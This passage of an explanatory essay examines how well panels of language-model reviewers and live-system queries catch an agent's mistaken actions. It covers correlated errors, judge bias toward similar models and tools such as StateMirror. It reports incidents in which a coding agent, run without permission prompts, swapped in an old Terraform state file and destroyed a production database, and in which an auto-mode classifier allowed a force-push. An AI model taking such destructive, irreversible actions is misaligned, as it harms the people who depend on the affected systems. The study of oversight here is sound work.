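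*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) derives the same effect for any chain of checks that must all accept an answer. In its worked example, half the answers are wrong at the start, each check catches 70 per cent of the errors, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 0.24 per cent of the answers accepted by five checks would be wrong. With the correlation, the share is 4.7 per cent, about 20 times as high. These figures come from a mathematical model, not from tests on real agents. Han recommends changing the model family, the type of input or the source of evidence instead of adding more checks. For orders_copy, a different model family might avoid a misreading, but it would still have only the old note to read.

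A company may also want a fixed standard for irreversible actions. Dietrich and List discuss such a standard in law, where a court convicts only if the probability of guilt exceeds some threshold, such as 95 per cent. They point out that if the evidence alone cannot raise the probability above the threshold, even a unanimous jury of ten million cannot. In this example, a company that accepted at most a 0.1 per cent chance of deleting a database in use could never approve the drop based on reviews alone.

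### What one query adds

Now suppose that the harness sends the server a state query about whether anything uses orders_copy. The answer is wrong 1 per cent of the time, whether or not the database is in use, and these errors have nothing to do with what the text contains. If the answer is "not in use" and nobody has reviewed the plan, the probability that the database is in use falls from 5 per cent to

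(0.05 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.05 per cent.

This is about a tenth of what any number of approvals can achieve. If three reviewers have already approved, the calculation starts from 0.55 per cent instead:

(0.0055 × 0.01) / (0.0055 × 0.01 + 0.9945 × 0.99) = 0.006 per cent.

The query helps because the second step of the derivation does not apply to it. Even when the text is fixed, the query is 99 times as likely to return "not in use" when the database is unused as when it is in use.

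The query result can also contradict the reviewers. If all three have approved the deletion and the query then indicates that something is using orders_copy, the probability that the database is in use rises from 0.55 per cent to 35 per cent. The query result is still more likely to be wrong than right, but few people would delete a database at those odds without looking further.

The assumption that the query's errors are independent of the text matters as much here as independence did for Condorcet. If the old note names the wrong server and the agent sends its query there, the note's mistake carries over into the answer. Queries also take time and require access to the system, so a harness would not send one before every trivial step.

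### What more reviewers can still do

Adding reviewers does correct misreadings. In the example, a single reviewer approves the drop in 14 per cent of the cases where the database is in use, and a majority of three reviewers approves it in 10.6 per cent. More reviewers cannot bring this below 10 per cent, because the evidence is misleading in 10 per cent of those cases. False alarms also fall, from 9.5 to 5.7 per cent of harmless drops, but cannot go below 5 per cent.

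Additional reviewers help more when the text is hard to read. If each reviewer judged the evidence correctly only 70 per cent of the time, the probability that the database is in use would be 2.6 per cent after one approval, 0.93 per cent after three and 0.55 per cent after ten. Weak reviewers therefore approach the same limit as strong ones but need more votes. For a long plan where the faults are in the text itself, a second and third reading may be well worth the money.

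The case for adding reviewers assumes that each one is better than chance at reading the evidence. If every model tends to trust a confident old note that a careful reader would doubt, a larger panel will agree on the mistake more reliably. *Odds Law* (2026) shows more generally that when voters share a cause of error, the probability of a wrong majority approaches, as the group grows, the probability of a situation in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If the shared cause makes voters less accurate but still better than chance, the majority still converges on the truth.

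A refusal is more informative than another approval. In the example, one refusal raises the probability that orders_copy is in use from 5 to 32 per cent, because reviewers refuse 86 per cent of drops of databases in use and only 9.5 per cent of other drops. Further refusals soon add little too, and even unanimous refusal by a large panel raises the probability only to 49 per cent. Most databases are unused to begin with, so about half of the cases that look suspicious are harmless. The refusals are a good reason to investigate, but they do not establish that anyone is using the database.

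When equally competent reviewers disagree, only the margin of the vote matters in Dietrich and List's formula. Two approvals and one refusal give the same probability as one approval, 0.81 per cent. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) shows that a narrow margin makes the majority less reliable even when advisers are fully independent. With 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 93.8 per cent of the time on average, but only 84.5 per cent of the time when the vote is eight to six.

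Sasahara and colleagues also point out that a user who receives only the verdicts cannot tell whether a unanimous panel is right or wrong. When reviewers share evidence, they are more often unanimously right and more often unanimously wrong. In the orders_copy example, three reviewers disagree in about 14 per cent of cases, while three independent reviewers with the same individual accuracy would disagree in about 26 per cent. Unusually low disagreement may therefore be a sign of shared errors, although Sasahara and colleagues caution that easy questions and unequal accuracy can also reduce disagreement.

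A company could instead let any single refusal block the drop. With three reviewers, this rule lets through only 8.6 per cent of the drops that would hit a database in use, but it also blocks 18.5 per cent of the harmless ones, up from 9.5 per cent with a single reviewer. With ten reviewers, it blocks 43 per cent of the harmless ones. Each extra reviewer sometimes refuses by mistake, so the agent carries out fewer drops of both kinds, and the share of those drops that hit a database in use stays at 0.55 per cent.

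Reviewers could also discuss the case before they vote. Discussion helps when participants start with different information, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that groups whose members think alike and know the same things gain little from it. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to models that receive evidence once and then argue over several rounds. On average, later rounds cannot contain more information about that evidence than earlier ones. They may still lead to better verdicts, since one model can point out that the note is fourteen months old. But the models will not learn about the invoicing service through discussion if nothing in the text refers to it.

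The strongest objection is that language models also draw on knowledge from outside the text. Their training data describes thousands of database servers, and they may have learned from it that teams often start using old test copies for live work. This knowledge can and should change how they interpret the note. If evidence of this kind looked safe in 50 per cent of the cases where the database was in use, instead of 10 per cent, the limit would be 2.7 per cent instead of 0.55 per cent, and a reviewer who knew this would be right to be more cautious.

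This general knowledge improves the estimate of P(U | e), but it is the same at every company. If two companies have the same records but only one has a billing team that uses orders_copy, a model can tell them apart only with information that differs between them, such as the billing team's configuration files.

A company could give those files to one of the reviewers, whose verdict would then be worth more than the others' because it would rest on additional evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case in which several doctors each run their own test on the same patient. If the tests are independent, adding doctors brings the group closer to certainty, though the Encyclopedia calls complete independence implausible even there. If three doctors all read the same laboratory report, the group would have the result of only one test.

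## How often different models make the same mistakes

The calculations for orders_copy assume that the reviewers misread the shared evidence independently. Real reviewers may also share their misreadings, which would make the second and third reviews worth even less. A company might hope to avoid this by using models from different developers.

Some software engineers once hoped to protect critical systems against bugs in a similar way, by having separate teams write the same program and deciding each output by a vote among the versions. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this idea. Students at two American universities, working independently, wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions rarely failed, but on 1,255 inputs at least two failed together, far more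 than would be expected if the failures were independent. Different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

### How to measure the overlap

The simplest measure is how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions they both get wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among those at random would agree a third of the time. The measure does not show how often both models are wrong. It is also useless for verdicts of "approve" or "block", because each case has only one wrong verdict and two reviewers that are both wrong always agree.

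Error consistency suits such verdicts better. It starts from c_obs, the share of cases in which the two reviewers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, that share should be

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

Error consistency is the excess over this figure, as a fraction of the largest excess possible:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

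Suppose that two reviewers are each right 90 per cent of the time, so c_exp is 0.82. If they are both right in 87 per cent of cases and both wrong in 7 per cent, c_obs is 0.94 and k is 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.67. If their errors were independent, they would both be wrong in only 1 per cent of cases, one-seventh as often.

With more than two options, error consistency has two faults, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to correct. It counts two different wrong answers as agreement, and it ignores how confident each model was. Their own measure, CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), uses the probability that each model assigns to each option. For every question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. The average over all questions is the observed agreement. For questions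 with n options, the expected agreement is

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (n − 1),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer. The two figures then go into the same formula as before. If both models give the correct one of four options 80 per cent on average, the expected agreement is 0.653, and an observed agreement of 0.75 yields a CAPA of 0.28. A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

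When reviewers list faults instead of giving a verdict, researchers often compare their lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of faults both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found. If one reviewer finds faults A, B and C and another finds C and D, the index is 1/4. The index doesn't correct for chance overlap, and it changes with the number of faults each reviewer finds.

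These measures don't show why errors coincide. In the orders_copy example, each reviewer misreads the evidence independently, but two reviewers have an error consistency of 0.61 on databases in use. When both approve, the evidence itself nearly always looks safe. A high score can therefore come from a habit two models share, a hard question, or a misleading document both have read.

### The leaderboard studies of 2025

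In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared models' published answers from two leaderboards. Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option exam questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard had answers from 349 open models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent by chance. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they did so 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance.

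The errors of more accurate models overlapped more, even when the models came from different developers. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher when two models had the same developer, and about 5.5 points higher for each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

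The newest models in the Helm data date from October 2024, so these percentages do not describe the models used as reviewers in 2026. Goel and colleagues used a stricter measure, CAPA, and found the same trend in 130 models from roughly that period. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model only with models in its group from other developers, and found that CAPA rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

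The chance figures in both studies assume that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options. But exam writers deliberately make some wrong options tempting, and people who had studied separately would probably also agree on those more than a third of the time. An error in the answer key would inflate the overlap too, because two models that both gave the true answer would count as making the same mistake. Such cases would make up a larger share of the mistakes counted against accurate models, which make fewer real ones. The results are good evidence that models make the same mistakes, but weaker evidence that they do so because of a defect specific to models.

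A reviewer is more likely to miss an agent's mistakes if it would have made them too, even if the two models have different names. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grading model overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others. Every judge gave higher scores to models that were more similar to it, even after adjusting for accuracy. The judge Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51 per cent.

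### Law questions and forecasts in 2026

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models, including newer ones such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5 per cent.

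Manrique and colleagues attribute the panel's failure to beat its best member to correlated errors. Some voters were weak, with individual accuracy ranging from 57.7 to 90.5 per cent and averaging about 75, but this cannot fully explain the failure. Fifteen models with an average accuracy of 75 per cent and independent errors would produce a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time. The panel's majority was correct only 84.3 per cent of the time, so the models' errors must have coincided often.

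Majority voting would have helped a user who did not know which model to trust, because the panel did better than eleven of its fifteen members. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is therefore too strong. But a user who already knew that Gemini was the strongest would have lost six points by adding the other fourteen models.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, and take this to mean that the models collectively knew the answers. But if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 per cent of the time.

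The models failed the hardest questions for several reasons. Two resemble the case of the missing invoicing service, because the models lacked information they needed. Some questions concerned a particular government resolution whose text was not in the prompt, and at least one depended on a court ruling issued too late to be in the models' training data. Almost every model failed on these, and adding a sixteenth would have made little difference. On other hard questions, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to choose a concrete, plausible option instead. They made the same error of interpretation on these questions even though they had all the information.

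*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a mean correlation of 0.77. The models estimated the probability of "yes" for 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation was 0.78 when he left out the questions whose answers were probably in the models' training data. He concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise".

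This measure cannot support so strong a conclusion, because every model's error depends on the same outcome. Every forecast below 1 is too low if the answer is yes, and every forecast above 0 is too high if it is no. Suppose that 40 per cent of the outcomes are yes and that two people independently write down random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, without reading the questions. Their errors will still have a correlation of 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.04) = 0.86. Spiro contrasts his figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that comparison would require the same measure on the same questions.

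All three models overestimated the chance of a yes answer, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared fault. Averaging their forecasts cannot remove an error they all make in the same direction. They also all worked from the same text, each question's title and background description.

### Evidence for a second model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reports an experiment on reviews of written work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean. The 30 pieces contained 150 planted errors, five in each, such as a false statement, an internal contradiction or a missing function. Reviewers listed the faults they found, and a program matched their lists with the planted errors. The same-model reviewer was Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it had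 written the piece. The strongest reviewer from another developer was GPT-5.4.

| Reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| One same-model review | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| One GPT-5.4 review | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| Two same-model reviews | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One of each | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two GPT-5.4 reviews, 29 pieces | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One of each, same 29 pieces | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

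For the same number of reviews, the mixed pair found 14 percentage points more errors than the same-model pair (95 per cent confidence interval 6.7 to 22 points). Of the 85 errors that at least one of the two models found, both found 35 (a Jaccard index of 41 per cent). If they had found errors independently, they would have shared about 24 and found about 96 between them. So even here the second model added less than an independent reviewer of equal skill would have, but it still found 29 errors that the first had missed.

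The experiment does not separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one. Against two GPT-5.4 reviews, the mixed pair's advantage was only 4.1 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 10.3, so there may have been no advantage. The quality of the same-model reviews also varied widely, with 56 errors in one run and 37 and 29 in the others. The second review in the same-model pair was therefore much poorer than the GPT-5.4 review that replaced it in the mixed pair.

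Song is the study's only author, and the sample of 30 pieces is small. He chose the comparison after the fact, and the headline result comes from one of the better pairings. Across all runs, mixed pairs found 44.7 to 56.7 per cent of the errors and same-model pairs found 30 to 42.7 per cent. The same-model records contain no raw output to check. Nobody audited the matching program by hand, and it may have undercounted the errors found by reviews in English, because it compared their words with Korean descriptions. In the run behind the headline result, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English. Mixed pairs plausibly find more errors, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

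A weaker reviewer, the small and cheap Gemini 2.5 Flash, did not help in the same way. When it also had the original request, it found 20 per cent of the planted errors in an average review, compared with 27 per cent for the same-model reviewer. The kind of work seems to matter too. On the tutorials, reviewers from other developers all scored better than Claude did on its own writing, while on code the same-model reviewer scored better. Song did not test these differences for significance.

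A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song ran a keyword search on 1,995 false alarms by reviewers from other developers. In 136 of them, the reviewer had apparently objected to a tool or feature from Claude's developer on the mistaken grounds that it did not exist. A different model is used as the reviewer because its knowledge differs from the author's, but in these cases the author was right.

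*VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes an agent built to search for a proof of an open problem about how much of a conversation can be lost before its message becomes unrecoverable. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each checked any proof the agent presented as complete, and the system accepted it only if all three approved. Of the twelve proofs that reached this stage, Gemini approved three that GPT rejected, calling one of them "mathematically rigorous, complete". If Gemini had been the only checker, the system would have accepted all three as solutions to the problem.

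No expert checked the three approvals, but they were probably wrong, since Xu and colleagues report no progress on the problem. Ten of the twelve proofs came from a run in which Gemini also wrote the proofs, so an independent second run of Gemini, or any checker other than the author, might have done as well as GPT. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether GPT did better because it was a different model or because it had not written the proofs.

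In ten of the twelve cases, the third checker, Claude, returned an error or an answer that the program could not read, and the system recorded this as a rejection. Because approval had to be unanimous, those ten proofs would have failed even if they had been perfect. A panel that rejects everything avoids false approvals without checking anything. A harness with several reviewers should therefore record a missing verdict separately from a rejection and alert someone when a reviewer stops working.

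### When a panel accepts an unsupported claim

In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) report an experiment with a shared social-media feed in which every post was truthful. Majority votes still accepted rumours, meaning claims that the posts did not establish but that were not necessarily false, 59.6 to 75 per cent of the time. A judge that reviewed the voters' reports accepted them 57.7 to 69.5 per cent of the time. The voters appear to have been five runs of the same model, so the experiment did not test a mixed panel. But twelve of fourteen models from several developers, tested individually, accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time, so there is little reason to expect that mixing them would have solved the problem.

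The judge usually agreed with the voters, even though it could read the original posts as well as their reasoning. A reader could have noticed from the text alone that the posts did not support the claim, but most models filled the gap with a plausible story. The agent filled a similar gap when it inferred that orders_copy is unused.

Giving models more specific instructions worked better than adding more opinions. Hu and colleagues built a separate check of whether each post established the claim or only made it more plausible. When they gave the models the result, decisions became more accurate by 5.6 to 29 percentage points, even though the information in the feed had not changed. A reviewer of the orders_copy plan could likewise do better if its instructions in the harness were to name the line that establishes that no service uses the database, since no such line exists.

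### When a different model helps

In the studies where a second model helped, the error could be found by reading the text. Song's reviewers could find a contradiction by reading the tutorial, and a checker that can follow a proof can find a flawed step in it. Similarly, auto mode's classifier took "Clean up the PR" as permission to force-push, and a model that read those words more strictly could have blocked the command. But when all the evidence points to the wrong answer, a second model is like an extra juror in Dietrich and List's jury model, who sees the same misleading evidence as the others.

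The second reviewer also has to be capable of finding the fault, but the strongest models tend to be the most alike. Even so, choosing a weak reviewer for variety is a poor solution. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank applicants. Firms that used the latest model from each developer made better matches than firms that used models picked at random, although the latest models' errors were more alike. Song's results with Gemini 2.5 Flash are consistent with this. Between two reviewers of similar skill, it makes sense to prefer the one that makes different mistakes.

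Before paying for a second reviewer, a company can measure the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one catches, which is the most relevant figure for judging what it would add. In Song's main run, the first same-model review missed 94 errors. A second same-model review caught 8 (9 per cent), while the GPT-5.4 review caught 29 (31 per cent). Overall accuracy would not show this difference, because a second reviewer can score well by catching the same errors as the first.

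If either reviewer can block an action, the company should measure the added false alarms in the same way. It also helps to sort the remaining misses by whether the text contained the fact the reviewers needed. If it did, a different model or a more pointed question may find the fact, but if it didn't, as with orders_copy, the reviewer needs a new source of information.

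## How a query of the live system works

The reviewers of the plan to drop orders_copy needed a fact they could get only from the database server. To get such a fact before an action runs, a program has to extract the conditions the action depends on, turn each one into a yes-or-no test, run the tests against the live system without changing anything, and report which conditions are false. Extraction is the hardest step because the conditions are rarely stated in the command.

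### From a command to a list of tests

StateMirror, the tool that Shan and colleagues built for coding agents, carries out these steps inside the harness. Suppose that an agent working in the folder /repo proposes the command "python reproduce.py", which runs a script. StateMirror derives two conditions from it:

- file_exists(/repo/reproduce.py)
- parent_dir_exists(/repo)

StateMirror then checks the live folder. The folder exists but contains no file called reproduce.py, so StateMirror returns a warning that names the missing file. The agent can now write the script or correct the path instead of running a command that would crash.

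In the notation of Shan and colleagues, a is the action and s is the state of the system just before it. φ(a) is the set of conditions that the action takes for granted, which they call predicates, and ψ(p, s) is the answer the system gives when StateMirror tests predicate p. The false assumptions are then

H(a, s) = { p | p ∈ φ(a), ψ(p, s) = false }.

In the example, φ(a) has two members and H(a, s) has one, file_exists(/repo/reproduce.py). Shan and colleagues call an action a hallucinated tool call if H(a, s) has any members. If H(a, s) is empty, StateMirror lets the action run. H(a, s) can be empty because every assumption was true, or because φ(a) left out the false one and StateMirror never checked it.

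StateMirror extracts conditions by fixed rules, without using a language model. The rules depend on the operation. For example, reading a file requires the file to exist, while creating one generally requires only that its folder exist. When a command runs a Python script, StateMirror also parses the script. It derives from the line "from dvc import DVC" that the package dvc must be installed and must define something called DVC. In one recorded case, the package was installed but did not define DVC, so the script would have stopped with an error.

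### The test of 2,508 actions

In October 2026, Shan and colleagues reported a test of StateMirror on 2,508 actions from 1,197 unsuccessful runs by four coding agents. A program first searched the records for error messages and found 2,687 actions that seemed to have gone wrong. For each one, the researchers replayed the agent's earlier edits to rebuild the project folder as it was just before the action. Annotators then judged independently whether the action relied on something that was not there.

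The researchers discarded 12 actions because they could not rebuild the environment, and another 167 because the stated conditions held in the rebuilt folder. Of the remaining actions, 1,401 relied on a false assumption. The other 1,107 did not, although the search for errors had also found them.

Three language models judged the same actions. Each received the proposed action, information about the repository and a summary of the earlier edits, but not the result of running the action. The models had to infer the folder's contents from this information, whereas StateMirror could inspect the folder directly. Shan and colleagues also tested a linter, which searches code for faults such as undefined names, and a version of StateMirror that flagged every condition it extracted without testing any of them.

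| | False assumptions caught (of 1,401) | False alarms (of 1,107) | F1 | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 1,011 (72%) | 64 (6%) | 0.817 | 1.5 ms |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 749 (53%) | 330 (30%) | 0.604 | 17.7 s |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 759 (54%) | 427 (39%) | 0.587 | 14.5 s |
| Kimi K3 | 624 (45%) | 185 (17%) | 0.565 | 16.8 s |
| Extraction without testing | 1,371 (98%) | 995 (90%) | 0.728 | 0.75 ms |
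| Linter | 35 (2%) | 131 (12%) | 0.045 | under 0.01 ms |

F1 combines precision P and recall R into one figure, 2PR / (P + R). For StateMirror, that is 2 × 0.940 × 0.722 / (0.940 + 0.722) = 0.817.

F1 is a poor guide to the judges' quality because more than half of the test actions were bad. A program that flagged all 2,508 actions would score 0.717, higher than any of the three judges. The version that extracted conditions without testing them flagged almost all of them and scored 0.728. Kimi K3 was right more often than the other two judges but has the lowest F1 because it flagged the fewest actions. Bad calls are much rarer in ordinary work. Shan and colleagues had earlier confirmed 9,595 among 120,801 calls by one agent, about 8 per cent. A program that flagged all 120,801 would score only about 0.15.

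StateMirror caught more false assumptions than any of the judges and also raised fewer false alarms, so its advantage over them does not depend on F1. But StateMirror is a program that could inspect the folder, while the judges were models that could not. The comparison is therefore good evidence that inspecting the folder helps, but little evidence of how a model would do if it could inspect the folder too.

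The difference in speed is specific to this setting, where StateMirror mostly reads files on the same machine. Even so, one check in twenty took longer than 0.3 seconds. A query to a cloud provider usually takes hundreds of milliseconds for each object, according to HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State*, in the Terraform manual. Querying the provider would still be much faster than using a judge if an action depended on only a few objects.

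### What StateMirror missed

StateMirror missed 390 of the 1,401 false assumptions (28 per cent). Shan and colleagues attribute 201 of these misses to extracting conditions from code or commands, 87 to reconstructing files that the action relied on, and only 13 to testing the live state itself. StateMirror had no rule for finding some conditions hidden in a command's options or a library function's inputs.

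The version without testing flagged 1,371 of the bad actions, so StateMirror's rules had extracted at least one condition from nearly all of them. In 360 of those cases, none of the extracted conditions tested false. A report that all the tests passed is therefore weak evidence unless the reader knows what the tests were. *ACCORD* (2026) handles extraction differently. Before each action that changes the environment, a second model decides which read-only queries to send.

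Recall was lower still on runs in which the agent eventually solved its task. StateMirror caught 53 per cent of the 823 confirmed false assumptions in those runs. It missed the rest mainly because many of the errors depended on values or temporary files that existed only while the program was running. Shan and colleagues report a precision of 98.9 per cent on this set, but 95 per cent of the actions in the set were bad to begin with.

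StateMirror also treats unknown facts as if they were true. If a script computes a file's path as it runs, StateMirror omits any condition that depends on that path. If a test gives no reliable answer, StateMirror passes the condition and records the uncertainty. This is reasonable for a coding agent, which usually loses only a few steps when a command fails. The same rule would be dangerous for a deletion. If the harness lacked permission to read the server's connection history, the missing answer would count in favour of dropping orders_copy.

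The false alarms are less of a concern. The 1,107 actions without a false assumption all came from a search for errors, so they are not typical of an agent's harmless calls. Shan and colleagues also ran StateMirror alongside a working agent on 385 tasks, where it checked 3,829 actions without blocking any. It issued 50 warnings, and 46 of the flagged actions failed as soon as they ran.

### Failed commands and silent damage

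The errors in this test were mostly missing packages, missing files and wrong names. A command that depends on them usually fails with a message, and the agent tries something else, so catching these errors early mainly saves time. Shan and colleagues replayed 79 runs up to the point where StateMirror had found a problem, then let the agent continue with StateMirror blocking bad calls. The average time per task fell from 739 to 623 seconds, and the agent used 12 per cent fewer tokens, the units of text that models process. It solved 48 of the 79 tasks, the same number as without the blocking.

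The test probably also leaves out commands that ran without error on the wrong target, because the researchers found their cases by searching for error messages. Dropping orders_copy, for example, would have produced no error. Rules like StateMirror's might derive from the command that the database must exist and that the agent's account must have the right to delete it. Both conditions are true, so the check would pass. The command is safe only if no service is using the database, but it runs either way, so someone who knows what a deletion can destroy has to add that condition.

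In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for an action that takes effect on the wrong target without raising an error. In one experiment, Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 Python files, then altered the files slightly, as another person might after the agent had read them. Some edits identified their target by line number, such as "replace lines 40 to 52". When a file's contents had shifted by one line, these edits damaged 99.1 per cent of the files without any warning. Althoubi shifted the files on purpose, so this figure does not measure how often files shift in practice.

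Other edits quoted the text they were to replace, so the program applying them could check whether that text was in the file and refuse the edit if it was not. When the program required an exact match and refused edits whose quoted text appeared in more than one place, none of these edits caused silent damage. However, only 17.6 per cent of them succeeded on the altered files, because even a change in indentation prevented a match. Looser matching raised the success rate to 97.7 per cent, but the remaining 2.3 per cent were silently applied in the wrong place. When an edit changed two separate parts of a file, that share rose to 39 per cent.

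An agent can make its assumptions easier to test by writing them into the action. If it asked to delete "orders_copy, last written to before August 2025" instead of just "orders_copy", the harness would have a date to compare with the server's answer.

Althoubi also tested commands typed into a terminal, using a check that looks for the program, has the shell parse the command without running it, and compares the command's options with the program's help text. It caught 95.8 per cent of 7,944 invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of 1,986 valid ones. All the false alarms came from the help-text comparison, which failed to find options that the program accepts. The first two steps raised none because they query the shell directly, whereas the help text only describes what the program accepts.

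Some of these results follow from how Althoubi designed the experiment. The first two tests caught half of the invalid commands, but they were designed for two of the four kinds of error, and each kind made up a quarter of the sample. For invalid options, Althoubi took both the check's list and the correct answers from the programs' help text, so the list and the answers are less independent than the paper claims.

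### Direct reads, previews and dry runs

The simplest query is a direct read of one fact. Its value depends on the question, even when every answer is accurate. Suppose that the harness questions the database server at ten in the morning, while the invoicing service uses orders_copy only at night:

| Question | Answer | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does orders_copy exist? | Yes | Whether anyone needs it |
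| Who owns it? | The colleague who created it | Who uses it now |
| Which accounts are connected? | None | Whether a service connects at other times |
| When was the last write? | 2.14 this morning | Which service wrote the data, and why |
| Which accounts connected in the past month? | The invoicing service and a backup program | Whether a service connects less than once a month |

Someone who checked only current connections could delete a database in use, because a service that uses it may not be connected at that moment. The connection history, if the server keeps one, includes services that only read from the database as well as those that write to it. A query about ownership identifies someone to ask but does not show whether the database is in use.

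A preview describes the effects of a proposed change without making it. For example, Terraform's plan command reads the current state of the objects that Terraform manages, compares them with the user's configuration, and lists what Terraform would create, change or delete (HashiCorp, *terraform plan command*). A preview removes some of the guesswork from extraction, because the program that would make the change works out which objects it would affect. Someone still has to decide which effects are unacceptable. A preview of dropping orders_copy might list only a 240-gigabyte database, which the agent intended to delete.

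In a dry run, a program goes through a task but skips the steps that have effects. For "make clean", the command Wu and colleagues used in their test of hidden harm, the option -n prints the commands that make would run. This exposes a deletion written in the Makefile, but not one inside another program that the Makefile starts. Running "make clean" on a copy of the project in a sandbox, as Wu and colleagues did, would reveal both. However, a sandbox shows only what happens to the things copied into it. Dropping a copy of orders_copy there would succeed without disturbing the invoicing service, because that service is not in the sandbox.

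### The system and the records about it

A program meant to query the live system can also query a record of it by mistake. Terraform keeps a list of what it manages, called the state file, which links each entry in the user's configuration to a real object, such as a particular server. Storing these links is the file's main purpose, according to HashiCorp's *State*. Early prototypes of Terraform had no state file and used tags in the cloud account to identify objects, but some kinds of object do not support tags.

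By default, Terraform queries the cloud account before it makes a plan, to refresh its information about the objects in the state file. It doesn't check objects that are missing from the file. Some users with many objects turn the refresh off to save time, and Terraform then treats the stored values as what HashiCorp calls "the record of truth".

Terraform began to duplicate Alexey Grigorev's infrastructure because the state file was still on his old computer. In an interview for Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls expecting five or six new objects when the plan listed about a hundred. The plan showed the mistake, but he was running Claude Code without permission prompts, so the agent started creating the objects before he had taken in the number. A harness could have counted the new objects automatically and refused any plan that created more than ten.

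The clean-up began with the right kind of query, one that used data from the cloud account itself. Grigorev, who posts as alexeyondata, asked for a list of the new objects before the agent deleted any. He reports that the agent used Amazon's command-line tool to work out which objects were new. He noticed no damage to production while the agent was deleting them one by one.

Grigorev did not notice when the agent swapped in the old state file, and he and the agent kept treating the file as a list of duplicates. But HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* explains that "terraform destroy" removes everything Terraform manages under a configuration, which now included production.

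Refreshing the file from the cloud account would not have prevented the loss. The file accurately described existing objects, so a check that it matched the system would have passed. The plan was safe only if every object on the list had been created that evening. A query of the cloud account could have shown that this was false, for instance by returning the creation date of a database that held two and a half years of coursework.

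A preview could also have helped. The command "terraform plan -destroy" lists what Terraform would delete without deleting it, and the list would have included the production database. Terraform normally shows such a plan and waits for approval before it destroys anything, but according to Grigorev's timeline, the destroy command ran with automatic approval. He had noticed an unexpectedly long list earlier that night, so he might well have recognised the database's name in this one.

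The backups are a second example of a misleading record. After the deletion, Grigorev found an entry in Amazon's event log showing that a backup had been made at 2 a.m. that day. The entry was true, but the backup had disappeared along with the database. A check that read only the log would have reported that the backup still existed.

His new safeguards include a much better test. Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and counts the rows in one table. This shows that the backup can be restored and contains at least some data, which no log entry can show. The test creates a temporary database in the cloud account, so it is not strictly a read-only query, but it does not change the production database. He also keeps further backups in separate storage, so deleting the database does not delete them.

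A query of a live system can search the wrong part of it. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, Terraform reports that a server "has been deleted" because it looked in a different region from the one where the user created the server, which is still running there. A "not found" result therefore shows that an object doesn't exist only if the query covered every place where the object could be.

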